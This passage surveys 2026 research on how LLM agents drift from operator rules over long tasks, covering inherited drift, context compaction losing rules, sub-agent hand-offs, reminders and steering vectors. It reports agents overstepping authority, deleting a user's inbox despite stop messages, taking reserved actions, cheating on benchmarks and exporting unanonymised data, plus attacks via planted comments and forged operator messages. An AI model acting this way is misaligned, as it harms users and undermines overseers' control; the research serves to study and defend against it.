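In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the stock-trading experiment with newer models, using 10 seeds and the more explicit kind of prompt. They scored drift from the agent's holdings at each step, so an agent that corrected itself could return to a score of zero. Over 30 steps of pressure, GPT-4o mini drifted again, while GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at zero apart from minor fluctuations.

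The researchers then took a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had each newer model continue it for 10 more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally made the drift worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to bring the portfolio back into line with it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently recovered, and only GPT-5.1 did so when the earlier run included a 32-step phase with a temporary goal. In that case, the other models mostly invested new money correctly but did not sell the old holdings, as Arike and colleagues had also found.

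The wording of the prompt explains some of this. GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held. Stating this made little difference for the other models.

A model's own history can have the same effect on it as a weaker model's history. Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then replaced that goal in the system prompt with low emissions and ran 10 more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models. If an operator tightened the folder rule at step 100 by editing the system prompt, the agent could likewise keep following the old rule.

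A short test of the instruction hierarchy, meaning how reliably a model ranks the system prompt above the user's requests, did not reliably identify the models that resist drift. The researchers placed a user message demanding low emissions directly after a system prompt demanding profit, and observed 10 steps in each of 10 runs. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B came next, although it had readily inherited drift. The Gemini models and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly obeyed the user, yet they had resisted drift better than Qwen3-235B in several settings. One possible explanation is that inherited drift comes from imitating earlier actions, which a test with contradictory orders does not measure.

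How much drift a model inherits also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to rank insured patients first while messages urged it to rank by medical need. Every newer model except Qwen3-235B recovered well after taking over a drifting run. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue leaves less room for error than managing a portfolio with many tools. But even without a takeover, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the reasoning version of Sonnet drifted somewhat over 45 steps, so resistance in one environment does not guarantee it in another. The main stock-trading takeover relied on a single GPT-4o mini run, and other histories might have affected the same models differently.

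### When a rule conflicts with the model's values

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) used a setup closer to how companies use these models. It tested OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that loads a project's rules file into its system prompt. Each file contained a rule that favoured one value over another, such as saving time by not re-checking users' login tokens before payments. The agent then received 12 programming tasks in random order, so that any rise in violations could not be due to harder tasks coming last. In some conditions, comments in the code argued against the rule.

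The researchers ran each condition 10 times per model and searched the resulting code for patterns that showed a violation. A second model judged whether violations were deliberate.

| Values in conflict | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok Code Fast 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of data and privacy | Broke the pro-usefulness rule almost always under pressure, never without it | Often broke the pro-usefulness rule under pressure | Deliberately broke only the pro-privacy rule, under pressure |
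| Convenience and security | Broke the pro-convenience rule more often as the run went on, with or without pressure | Broke the pro-convenience rule more often as the run went on, under pressure | Broke the pro-convenience rule more often as the run went on, even without pressure |
| Efficiency and security | Under pressure, broke the pro-efficiency rule in 100% of runs by step 9 | No violations | Violations throughout one run, none in the others |

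GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 drifted mostly towards caution. They almost never broke rules that protected privacy or security, but were much more likely to break rules that went against these values. In the privacy experiment, Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from caution, exporting user records without anonymising them after reading comments in favour of complete data. An attacker who can add comments to a codebase could exploit either tendency, for instance by inventing a security concern so that an agent ignores a legitimate instruction.

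In the runs with pressure, persuasive comments accumulate as the context grows, so it is unclear which of the two causes a rise in violations. The runs without pressure are more informative because they don't include these comments. In those runs, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly broke the convenience rule, which required them to write test passwords into every module. The judge found no clear intent in these cases, so the agents may simply have stopped including the passwords. If so, they became less likely to perform a required action within runs of only 12 tasks.

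### Do prohibitions fade while required actions last?

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) argues that models break prohibitions more often as the context grows but keep performing required actions. If so, many safety rules would become less reliable over long tasks, because they are prohibitions, such as never revealing a password. The experiment ran 4,416 trials with 12 models. In each trial, a model investigates a simulated server failure, and at turn 2 it reads a policy file with three required actions and five prohibitions, all about formatting. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asks for a long incident report, and a program checks the report against all eight rules. Each combination of model, condition and depth has about 30 trials.

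In the most quoted result, Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of its reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but included a required incident number in every report. Gamage gives results for individual rules for only four of the 12 models. Three of them (Mistral Large 3, Qwen 3.5 and Nemotron 120B) show this pattern, and the fourth, Gemma 4 31B, broke a rule in only two of its 363 trials. For the other eight models, Gamage reports only how often they broke at least one rule, whether a ban or a requirement, so it is unclear whether they show the same pattern.

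The results by rule are less tidy than the title implies. These are the rates of compliance at turn 5 and turn 25 in the condition without added material:

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Nemotron 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% |
| End with an audit tag | 100% → 100% | 47% → 33% | 43% → 87% |
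| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 60% → 10% | 77% → 63% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% |
| No headers | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 97% |
| Never use the word "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% |

Most of the decline comes from the ban on bullet points, and in Mistral Large 3 the ban on code blocks adds to it. Compliance with the other prohibitions stayed at 87% or more. Qwen 3.5 was unreliable on a required action from the start. Gamage argues that difficulty cannot explain the gap, because the incident number rule and the bullet-point ban are both labeled "hard". But the ban on the first person is also labeled "hard", and compliance with it barely declined, so the labels are a poor guide to which rules will fail.

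The trials fall into three groups, or arms, that differ only in the tool descriptions the model receives. Arm A adds none, so it isolates the effect of a longer conversation. Arm B adds 20 descriptions of cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens, and the difference between B and A is the effect of adding them. Arm C instead adds 20 descriptions of monitoring tools, which are similar in structure and slightly longer but unrelated to cloud operations. If the failure rate in C matches B's, the length of the descriptions is responsible, whereas a rate close to A's means their content is responsible.

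In the two models that received all three treatments, Arm C's results were closer to Arm A's than to Arm B's. Length accounted for 38% of the added failures in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none in Llama 3.3 70B. This fits poorly with Gamage's explanation, attention dilution, because an equally long block of neutral text should dilute attention about as much. Across all trials, however, failures increased with the number of tokens and not with the number of turns. Neither model has results by rule, so we can't tell from Arm C why bullet points returned in the other models. In Mistral Large 3, compliance with the bullet-point ban at turn 5 was 73% without the cloud-tool descriptions and 50% with them, but by turn 25 it was 20% in both arms.

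The models also read the rules from a file rather than the system prompt. Models that give more weight to system prompts than to tool output might follow the same rules for longer if an operator put them in the system prompt.

### Does obeying a rule reinforce it?

Gamage also considers self-reinforcement as an explanation. As with the instruction to write in French, performing a required action leaves examples in the history for the model to copy, while obeying a prohibition leaves none. Gamage doubts that this fully explains the result, because some required actions had low compliance at turn 5. But reinforcement would need time to build up, and in Nemotron 120B all three required actions became more common between turn 5 and turn 25. Qwen 3.5's audit tag fits the explanation less well, because it was as visible in the history as the incident number, yet compliance never rose above 47%.

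A more direct test is to edit the model's history. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger for 400 steps and number every line. Without interference, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. In a separate experiment, Serval added 10 to one of the numbers the model had written, and in all 20 runs the model went on counting from the wrong value. Repeating the correct number before each later message fixed the count within two steps. The model was evidently continuing from the last number in its history, whether or not that number was correct.

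In one large experiment, an agent became less likely to perform a required action as it worked, so obeying the rule was not enough to reinforce it. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most sessions had a configuration file that told the agent to start every function it wrote or changed with a particular comment. Without the instruction, the comment never appeared. With it, the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each further function. At a constant rate, the odds at the fifteenth function would be less than half those at the first.

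The decline was uneven, with much of it in the first three or four functions. It also varied by task. There was no overall trend when the agent added a login system, but the odds fell by 17% with each function when it built an analytics page. McMillan noticed the pattern during the analysis and had not set out to test it. The sessions were fairly short, with a median of 14 turns and a maximum of 81.

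Compliance was lowest, at 45%, when the agent had to change existing code, compared with 71% on the analytics page. Existing code is full of functions without the comment, and the agent adds another each time it leaves the comment out. Together with Serval's experiment, this suggests that the context reinforces whatever behaviour it already contains, whether or not that behaviour follows the rule. A prohibition would then be at risk mainly after the agent first violates it, or when files and tool output are full of the forbidden thing. This is an inference from separate experiments, none of which compares the two kinds of rule while controlling what the history contains.

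Gamage recommends restating prohibitions before compliance falls below 50%, which for the bullet-point rule happened at about turn 11 in Mistral Large 3 and turn 7 in Qwen 3.5. The abstract presents this as restoring compliance, but none of the three arms restates the rules, so it remains a prediction that needs testing. Serval's results give some reason for caution, because even when the full ledger rules were repeated before every step, every run had errors in spotting duplicate records within 25 steps.

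### Longer histories

In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test safety rules, which have more serious consequences when broken than formatting rules do. In one of their 103 scenarios, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything. After many harmless, unrelated exchanges, the user asks the agent to resume the cleanup. The user repeats the rule in half the conditions, while in the rest it appears only in the earlier conversation. The long histories have 56 to 160 turns.

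| Tasks completed in violation of the rule | Short history, rule not repeated | Long history, rule repeated | Long history, rule not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% |

The first column shows that, after a short history, these models mostly applied the old rule to the new request. This matters because an agent might reasonably treat an old rule as no longer in force. The long histories contained only about 6,000 tokens, a small fraction of what such models can read, so the number of intervening exchanges or the change of subject may matter more than length. If each of ten resumed tasks independently carried GPT-5.5's 12.4% risk, the chance of at least one violation would be about 73%.

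Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied much longer sessions in *ContextEcho*, which draws on 57 real coding sessions, one of them with 9,643 agent steps. They copied the context at 12 points in that session and asked 23 models questions such as what their favourite programming language was. They scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how far it kept the usual assistant manner, then compared this with the score for an answer given after meaningless filler of the same length. In 17 of the 23 models, the real session lowered the score by at least 0.30. The drop often appeared by the earliest point measured and did not grow steadily afterwards.

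This is drift in manner rather than in obedience to a rule, though in some Claude models a larger drop came with more violations of a simple formatting instruction. Each question also followed only about 30,000 characters of context, so the experiment shows how text from late in a session affects a model, but not how hundreds of thousands of tokens do. It does suggest that drift doesn't have to build up gradually, so an operator who waits for a slow decline could miss a change that happened in the first part of the session.

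### Has newer training solved the problem?

There is a reasonable case that newer models largely keep to their system prompt over long tasks. Emails and news articles that pulled every model tested in 2025 away from its system prompt had almost no effect on most of their successors a year later. GPT-5.1 recovered even from another model's mistakes. In McMillan's test, moving the instruction from line 2 of a 250-line file to the last line made no detectable difference, although earlier work on long contexts had found that models often miss material in the middle.

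But most of these pressure tests use arguments, and newer models seem to resist arguments better than they discount examples and data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored the emails but could not fully undo a portfolio that a weaker model had built. *Sell Me This Stock* tested eight models in 23-turn financial advice sessions, where manipulated tool data led agents to make recommendations that did not fit the client's stated risk tolerance in 65% to 99% of turns. The agents treated the false data as true, without anyone arguing against the client's instructions. This is a different failure from forgetting a goal, but it has a similar result for the client.

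More capable models do not reliably do better either. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models multi-step office and software tasks that offered an unauthorised shortcut, such as searching a manager's mailbox to improve an email draft. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of tasks but overstepped its authority in 57% of runs. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in 3% of runs but completed 27% of tasks. Most tasks could be completed without overstepping, since at least one model managed this on 86% of them.

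These rates do not show how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only tasks where the agent overstepped in at least two of eight trial runs. The most common violation was collecting too much data early in the task. Better memory for the system prompt would not fix this, because the agent misjudged its limits from the start. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) similarly argues that, in runs of hundreds of steps, stating a constraint only in the prompt remains risky even with a stronger model.

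On balance, the evidence suggests that direct pressure is now a minor cause of drift in recent models, and that the contents of the context cause more of it. The earlier estimate that 18% of 200-step runs would break the folder rule assumed that steps were independent. If one edit outside the folder makes the next more likely, the same average rate would mean that fewer runs contain violations, but each of those runs contains many more. A scaffold that hands a half-finished task from a cheap model to a stronger one would also pass on those edits, and only some of the stronger models tested so far would reliably correct them.

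## What summaries and reminders do to instructions

In most of the experiments so far, the rule's text stayed in the context. On a long task, it may be lost, because the scaffold usually compacts the history before it exceeds the context window, the number of tokens the model can read at once.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) describes the usual procedure for summarising an agent's context. When the number of tokens used reaches a threshold, typically 90–95% of the context window, the scaffold prompts the model to summarise its work. It then opens a new context containing the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue, and discards the rest. Some scaffolds also keep the latest turns or the files in use.

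The scaffold copies the system prompt word for word, so a rule written there survives compaction. A rule that the user typed at step 40 reaches the new context only if the summary restates it. Compaction may strengthen a rule in the system prompt by increasing its share of the context. In the coding agent example, the folder rule made up 0.02% of the context at step 200. If a 2,000-token summary replaced everything after the opening instructions, the rule's share would rise to 0.4%.

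*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested how much a rule's location in the context matters by giving three models the same five company rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, in different places. Compaction added no violations when the rule was in the system message, but it raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool.

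Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a similar division. It advises users to put lasting rules in the CLAUDE.md file in the project's main folder. A CLAUDE.md file in a subfolder enters the message history only when the agent opens a file in that subfolder, and compaction then summarises it along with everything else. The payments folder would therefore be a bad place for the folder rule, because after compaction the rule would load again only when the agent worked in that folder, and it matters when the agent is working elsewhere.

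### An inbox and a lost instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported losing control of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent she had connected to her email. Yue says in a post reproduced on Willison's blog that she asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she wrote that the instruction was lost in the process. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

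Yue herself offered the compaction explanation, but the loss of an earlier instruction does not explain why the agent also carried on after she sent several messages telling it to stop. In a reply reproduced in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find and did not know whether she had missed one.

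*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The model reviewed an inbox under the same kind of instruction until the context exceeded 100,000 tokens. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, a scripted user message told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had kept the rule in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25, compared with 28 of the other 75.

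### How many rules the summaries drop

Wang and colleagues also inserted 15 different rules, one at a time, into contexts of about 100,000 tokens from chats, tool use and web research. The compaction methods they tested kept 17% of the rules on average. Many of the chat contexts joined more than a hundred separate conversations, so a summariser could reasonably have treated an early rule as out of date. But retention was also low in unbroken coding runs with 126 rules from real GitHub issues, where the best method kept 28.6%. In the tool-use setting, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the context grew.

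Salle and colleagues tested larger models on longer tasks, averaging up to 28 compactions per run. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch, and the first user message contained three rules against cheating. The summarisation prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, but GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

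Losses accumulate because each summary builds on the last. The average number of missing rules rose from 0.92 after the first compaction to 1.93 by the tenth. Some of this rise may reflect a change in the mix of models, since Opus 4.6 dropped the fewest rules and compacted less often than the GPT models.

Real users' instructions fared better. Salle and colleagues found that in 44 Claude Code sessions, the next summary kept 81% of 269 user constraints. It lost 6% of those describing a feature to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone, the category that includes the folder rule. An agent can recover what it is building by reading its own files, but a rule the user typed may exist only in the conversation. This also makes the loss hard to notice. Task scores for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 hardly changed when the researchers made compaction more frequent.

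Losing a rule does not always lead a model to break it, and violations can have other causes. In the runs by Salle and colleagues, cheating began before the first compaction, so lost rules cannot explain why it started. Chen isolated the effect of losing rules more directly with GLM-5.1. The model never broke the rules when it could read them in a full context of 5,900 tokens. It broke them in 60% of trials when it received a summary without them, and in none when Chen put them back into the same summary.

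The quality of the summary also mattered more than which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke company rules in 7% of trials when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Across seven models and nine rules, compaction raised the violation rate from 0% to 30%, and almost all the violations were of company rules. Compaction caused few violations of general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, because models often refuse such requests without being told to. Chen deliberately made the summaries very short, so the violation rate may be lower in an ordinary scaffold. Text planted in a document that the agent reads can also cause the summariser to omit a rule.

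### Handing work to sub-agents

An agent can also save context by giving part of its work to a sub-agent, another instance of a model with its own context window. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that a fork inherits the whole context but an ordinary sub-agent starts without it. It advises users to state in every brief which files and tools the sub-agent may use and which actions it may take. If the user typed the folder rule during the conversation and the brief leaves it out, an ordinary sub-agent may never receive it.

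Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MasDrift*, measured the effect of such hand-offs in 600 short office tasks, each with about four required steps. In each task, the user asked for preparation but reserved certain actions, such as issuing a payment, for their own approval. Across five models, a single agent carried out a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks. When supervisors divided the work among sub-agents, the rate was 11.7% overall, and it rose from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three. More than 70% of the cases where the approval rule disappeared or became weaker occurred at the first hand-off.

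Yet lost rules seem to explain only some of the violations. With three levels of supervisors, Qwen3.7 Plus carried out reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, but a judge model found the rule missing or weakened in only 1.3%. The judge missed about one in six losses in a comparison with human labels, far too few to explain the difference. Most of these sub-agents had probably received the rule and acted anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, often lost the rule but rarely took a reserved action. When Sol supervised the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano, however, the team took reserved actions in 24.9% of tasks.

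The most successful remedy was to have a separate agent, which never saw the hand-off messages, check every tool call against the user's original request. This reduced violations in every configuration and increased token use by 6.6% to 19.3%. Another remedy, passing a list of permissions down the chain, stopped the violations but also blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the task required, because supervisors narrowed the permissions too far.

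### Whether reminders keep drift at a stable level

The simplest remedy for a lost or fading rule is to state it again, as Gamage recommends. Unlike boosting attention scores, this needs no access to the model's internals. *Drift No More?* provides a mathematical model of how reminders work. It measures drift as D_t, the KL divergence at turn t between the tested model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which serves as the reference. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. From one turn to the next, drift changes as

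D_(t+1) = D_t + g_t(D_t) + η_t − δ_t

Here g_t is the systematic change, η_t is random noise of limited size, and δ_t is the effect of a reminder. If g_t reduces drift when drift is high, drift fluctuates around a level D* instead of growing without limit.

In the simplest case, g_t closes a fixed fraction 1 − λ of the gap between D_t and D* at each turn. A reminder that lowers D_t by δ at every turn then lowers the value at which D_t settles by δ/(1 − λ). After a single reminder, a fraction λ^k of the effect remains k turns later, so occasional reminders should produce temporary dips in D_t.

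In one study, three models of 7 to 70 billion parameters played customers in simulated retail and airline conversations of about ten turns. Reminders of the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced average divergence by 6% to 12%. A judge model's ratings of how well the replies fitted the goal rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5.

The evidence that drift settles at a stable level is weaker. In a separate eight-turn writing task, the researchers plotted the change in drift against its current value and interpreted a negative slope as a pull towards equilibrium. But independent random values around a fixed average would also give a slope of about −1, without any such pull. The slopes for the two Llama models without reminders were −1.05 and −1.43. With reminders, the slope for the 8-billion-parameter Llama was −2.44, which in a linear model implies swings that grow each turn. Reminders also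 raised the estimated equilibrium level for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, from 14.8 to 15.7. Drift did not grow without limit in these conversations, but they were too short to establish where it would settle after hundreds of agent steps.

### When to remind the model, and of what

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared types of reminder in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Every four turns, judge models scored the student's symptoms from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 and was still falling at the end.

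Some conversations had reminders after turns 8, 16 and 24. In others, the software added one whenever the score moved too far from its starting point. The table shows how much each approach slowed the decline compared with no reminders.

| Content of the reminder | Fixed schedule | Triggered by drift |
|---|---|---|
| Two sentences telling the model to remember its persona | 22% | 27% |
| The full persona description | 35% | 38% |
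| An instruction addressing the behaviour that had drifted | Not tested | 87% |

Triggering reminders by drift had no clear overall advantage over the fixed schedule, even though it typically produced four or five reminders instead of three. The reminders' content mattered more. Full descriptions worked somewhat better than short reminders, and targeted corrections worked much better than either. The 87% figure probably overstates the benefit of targeted corrections, because the model writing them was given the judges' scores for individual symptoms, and the final result came from the same judges scoring the same symptoms. The method also requires four judge models at every check and another model to write the correction.

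No type of reminder stopped the drift. When reminders followed a fixed schedule, the score fell by about five points over four-turn intervals without one and hardly changed over those with one. This fits the idea of temporary dips, but the software removed each reminder after one reply, and the effect of one that stayed in the context might last longer. Playing a persona is also a different task from using tools. For the folder rule, a scaffold could use the list of changed files to write a targeted correction, without judge models.

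### Storing rules apart from the conversation

Another approach is to keep standing rules outside the material that the scaffold summarises or searches. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Mistral-7B in conversations of 5 to 12 turns. A small classifier identifies lasting instructions and places them at the start of every prompt. The system retrieves other past exchanges only if they resemble the current question. The system scored 8.18 for following instructions with the separate store and 1.95 without it.

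Retrieval by topic caused the drop. An instruction such as "keep answers under 200 words" has little in common with a question about sport, so the system left it out. Mistral scored 5.76 when it received the full history, so the drop does not mean that models generally need such a store to follow rules. The classifier is also a weak point. It recognised 89% of lasting instructions, but only 62% of the inputs it selected were lasting instructions. Missing a lasting instruction did much more harm than storing an unnecessary sentence.

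The same approach helps with compaction. Wang and colleagues used a 9-billion-parameter model to extract rules from the user's messages and append them to each summary. This kept 90% to 95% of the rules, and compliance in a multiple-choice test rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Chen's version reinserts the exact text of the rules after each compaction. It added about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in all seven models, which still completed 99% of permitted actions. A real scaffold would also have to remove rules that the user withdraws, but the store that Hong and colleagues describe can only add rules.

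### Rules that a model reads and overrides

In the inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues also tried restating the rule in the first message after compaction. The number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13 out of 100. In one of the original sessions, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out. If other summaries contained the same error, the restated rule conflicted with the summary's description of the task but did not correct it.

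Storing the exact text does not fully solve this either. Chen added a forged operator message that purported to replace the stored rules. Violations rose from 0% to 17%, and labelling the rules as impossible to override lowered the rate only to 10%. Because genuine and forged updates both reach the model as text, Chen concludes that operators need a way to change rules that does not pass through the context.

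## Steering vectors over many turns

A steering vector is not part of the context, so a summary cannot drop it and a planted message cannot rewrite it.

The software adds αv to each new token's residual stream as the model processes it, so the 100,000th token receives the same vector as the tenth. Because the vector doesn't rely on attention to reach late tokens, it doesn't dilute as a prompt does. Over a long conversation, however, the context contains more and more text that the model wrote under steering, which can change the vector's effect.

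### What steering leaves in the text and the cache

Each steered token stays in the context, along with its altered cache entries. The model uses both to compute later tokens, where the vector is applied again. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, argue that this makes ordinary steering unstable, because each edit affects higher layers and later tokens, and small edits can compound until the model is oversteered.

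A simplified calculation suggests how far the cache alone can take this. Suppose steering shifts the value vector of every steered token by the same amount d, and an attention head gives steered tokens a total share s of its attention. Because attention weights sum to one, the head's output shifts by

s · d

At the start of a conversation, s is close to zero because most of the context is an unsteered prompt. As steered replies fill the context, s approaches 1 and the shift approaches d, but it cannot exceed d however many tokens the model writes. The shift can grow from layer to layer, since each layer works on input that the layers below have already shifted, but the number of layers is fixed. Stored edits would therefore act like a dose that rises over the first few turns and then levels off. This is only a rough guide, because it ignores the rescaling of vectors between layers and the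 shift in the keys, which changes how much attention steered tokens receive.

The contribution from the generated text has no such limit. If strong steering leads the model to repeat a phrase, the repetitions enter the context and make more repetition likely. The model can get stuck in this loop even if the contribution from the cache has stopped growing.

How large s becomes depends on which tokens the software steers. In the coding agent example, each step added 500 tokens. If the model wrote 100 of them and tools produced the rest, steering only the model's tokens would keep s near 20%, assuming attention is spread evenly. Steering every token would bring s close to 100%.

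Steering's persistence also depends on whether the server keeps the cache between turns or recomputes it from the stored text, a step called re-encoding. The server can re-encode the text with or without the steering vector.

| Set-up | Cache entries of the model's earlier replies | Cache entries of prompts, user messages and tool output | How earlier steering reaches later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
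| Keep the cache, with only generated tokens steered | Altered | Not altered directly | Text and cache |
| Re-encode with steering on every token | Altered | Altered | Text and cache |
| Re-encode without steering | Unaltered | Unaltered | Text only |

If the software re-encodes the history and steers exactly the same tokens at the same dose as before, it reproduces the old cache apart from rounding errors. Re-encoding with steering makes a difference only when it also steers text that the model did not write, and then the difference can be large. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) increased the dose until the output became corrupted. It used steering factors of up to 50 for a Gemma model and 80 for a Llama model when steering only output tokens, but no more than 3 for either when also steering the prompt. An operator who tunes a dose on generated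 tokens and then applies it to the whole history could therefore steer many times too strongly.

Herbster and colleagues compared adding a constant steering vector only to generated tokens with adding it at the same strength to all tokens, including the prompt. Their system prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to hide a failure from the user, and a judge model scored the honesty of single replies from 0 to 100. The score was 24 without steering, 38 with only generated tokens steered, and 75 with all tokens steered. With a prompt that called for dismissive replies, the compassion scores were 25, 62 and 78, in the same order. The researchers suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to write. Presumably it would also weaken a legitimate rule that conflicted with the vector, so an operator who steers every token of an agent's context should check that the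 agent still follows the system prompt.

*VERS* (2026) comes closest to testing whether stored edits build up. It steers reasoning models by adding a vector at each paragraph break, about 36 times per answer, that is meant to remove expressions of doubt. Every edited state stays in the cache, yet the effect neither faded nor grew out of control. Steering removed 99% to 100% of detected doubt at every position up to the 50th paragraph. Repetition fell over the course of a steered answer but stayed flat with a random vector.

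These edits were sparse because they applied only at paragraph breaks. *VERS* cites earlier work in which editing every token made the output incoherent after a few turns. Spacing out the edits may therefore preserve their effect without incoherence accumulating, at least within a single answer.

The same researchers took 789 steered answers (1.93 million tokens) and ran each through the model twice, once with the vector and once without. Because the text is identical in both runs, any difference in token probabilities must come from the activations. An agent evaluation could add a third run that keeps the steered cache but stops adding the vector. Comparing it with the other two would separate the effect of earlier steering stored in the cache from the effect of steering new tokens.

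### A 20-turn test

Xenos and colleagues tested constant steering in 20-turn conversations where the server kept the steered cache. For each method, they ran 30 conversations with Qwen3-8B, six on each of five concepts, with replies of up to 300 tokens. The table compares the averages over the first three and last three turns.

| Method | Replies that express the concept | Fluent replies | Both |
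|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference-of-means vector | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| Linear-AcT | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| Refined vector | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| No steering | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

The plain vector is the average difference used in Contrastive Activation Addition. Its effect on the concept did not fade, as expected, since the software reapplies the vector at every token. The joint score collapsed because the model got stuck repeating itself. Judged on the concept alone, the plain vector would look more persistent than the system prompt, even though nearly nine in ten replies were not fluent by the end.

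The refined vector came from the researchers' own method, Contrastive Covariance Steering. It starts from the difference between a concept's average activation, μ_t, and the average over all concepts, μ_G. It then keeps only the part that lies along directions in which the target concept varies more than the others do:

v_t = P_t (μ_t − μ_G)

Here P_t is the projection onto those directions. It removes much of what the examples share by accident, which could otherwise build up in the cache over 20 turns. The researchers isolated the projection's effect only on single replies, so its contribution to persistence is a plausible guess.

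Linear-AcT, which passes activations through a fitted transformation at several layers instead of adding a vector, also declined more slowly than the plain vector. The collapse therefore does not occur with every method that edits activations at every token.

The choice of dose may explain part of the collapse. For each method and concept, the researchers picked the dose that worked best in the first turn, which favours doses close to the limit of what the model tolerates. If stored edits raise the effective dose over the next few turns, they will push it past that limit. The model also used greedy decoding, which makes loops harder to escape. An operator who tuned the dose on the tenth turn might see less collapse but a weaker effect early on.

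The evidence is also narrow because it covers only five concepts (textures, pharmaceutical regulation, negative art criticism, mathematics, and islands and other places), all of which are topics to mention rather than ways to behave. Each percentage rests on about 90 replies, so the final gap between the refined vector's 80% and the system prompt's 71% could be due to chance. The plain vector's fall in fluency from 65% to 13% is far too large to be due to chance.

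### Steering at the start and then stopping

If the trouble comes from steering every token, one remedy is to steer strongly at first and then less. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, uses a dose that shrinks with each generated token t:

α_t = α / (1 + ωt)^k

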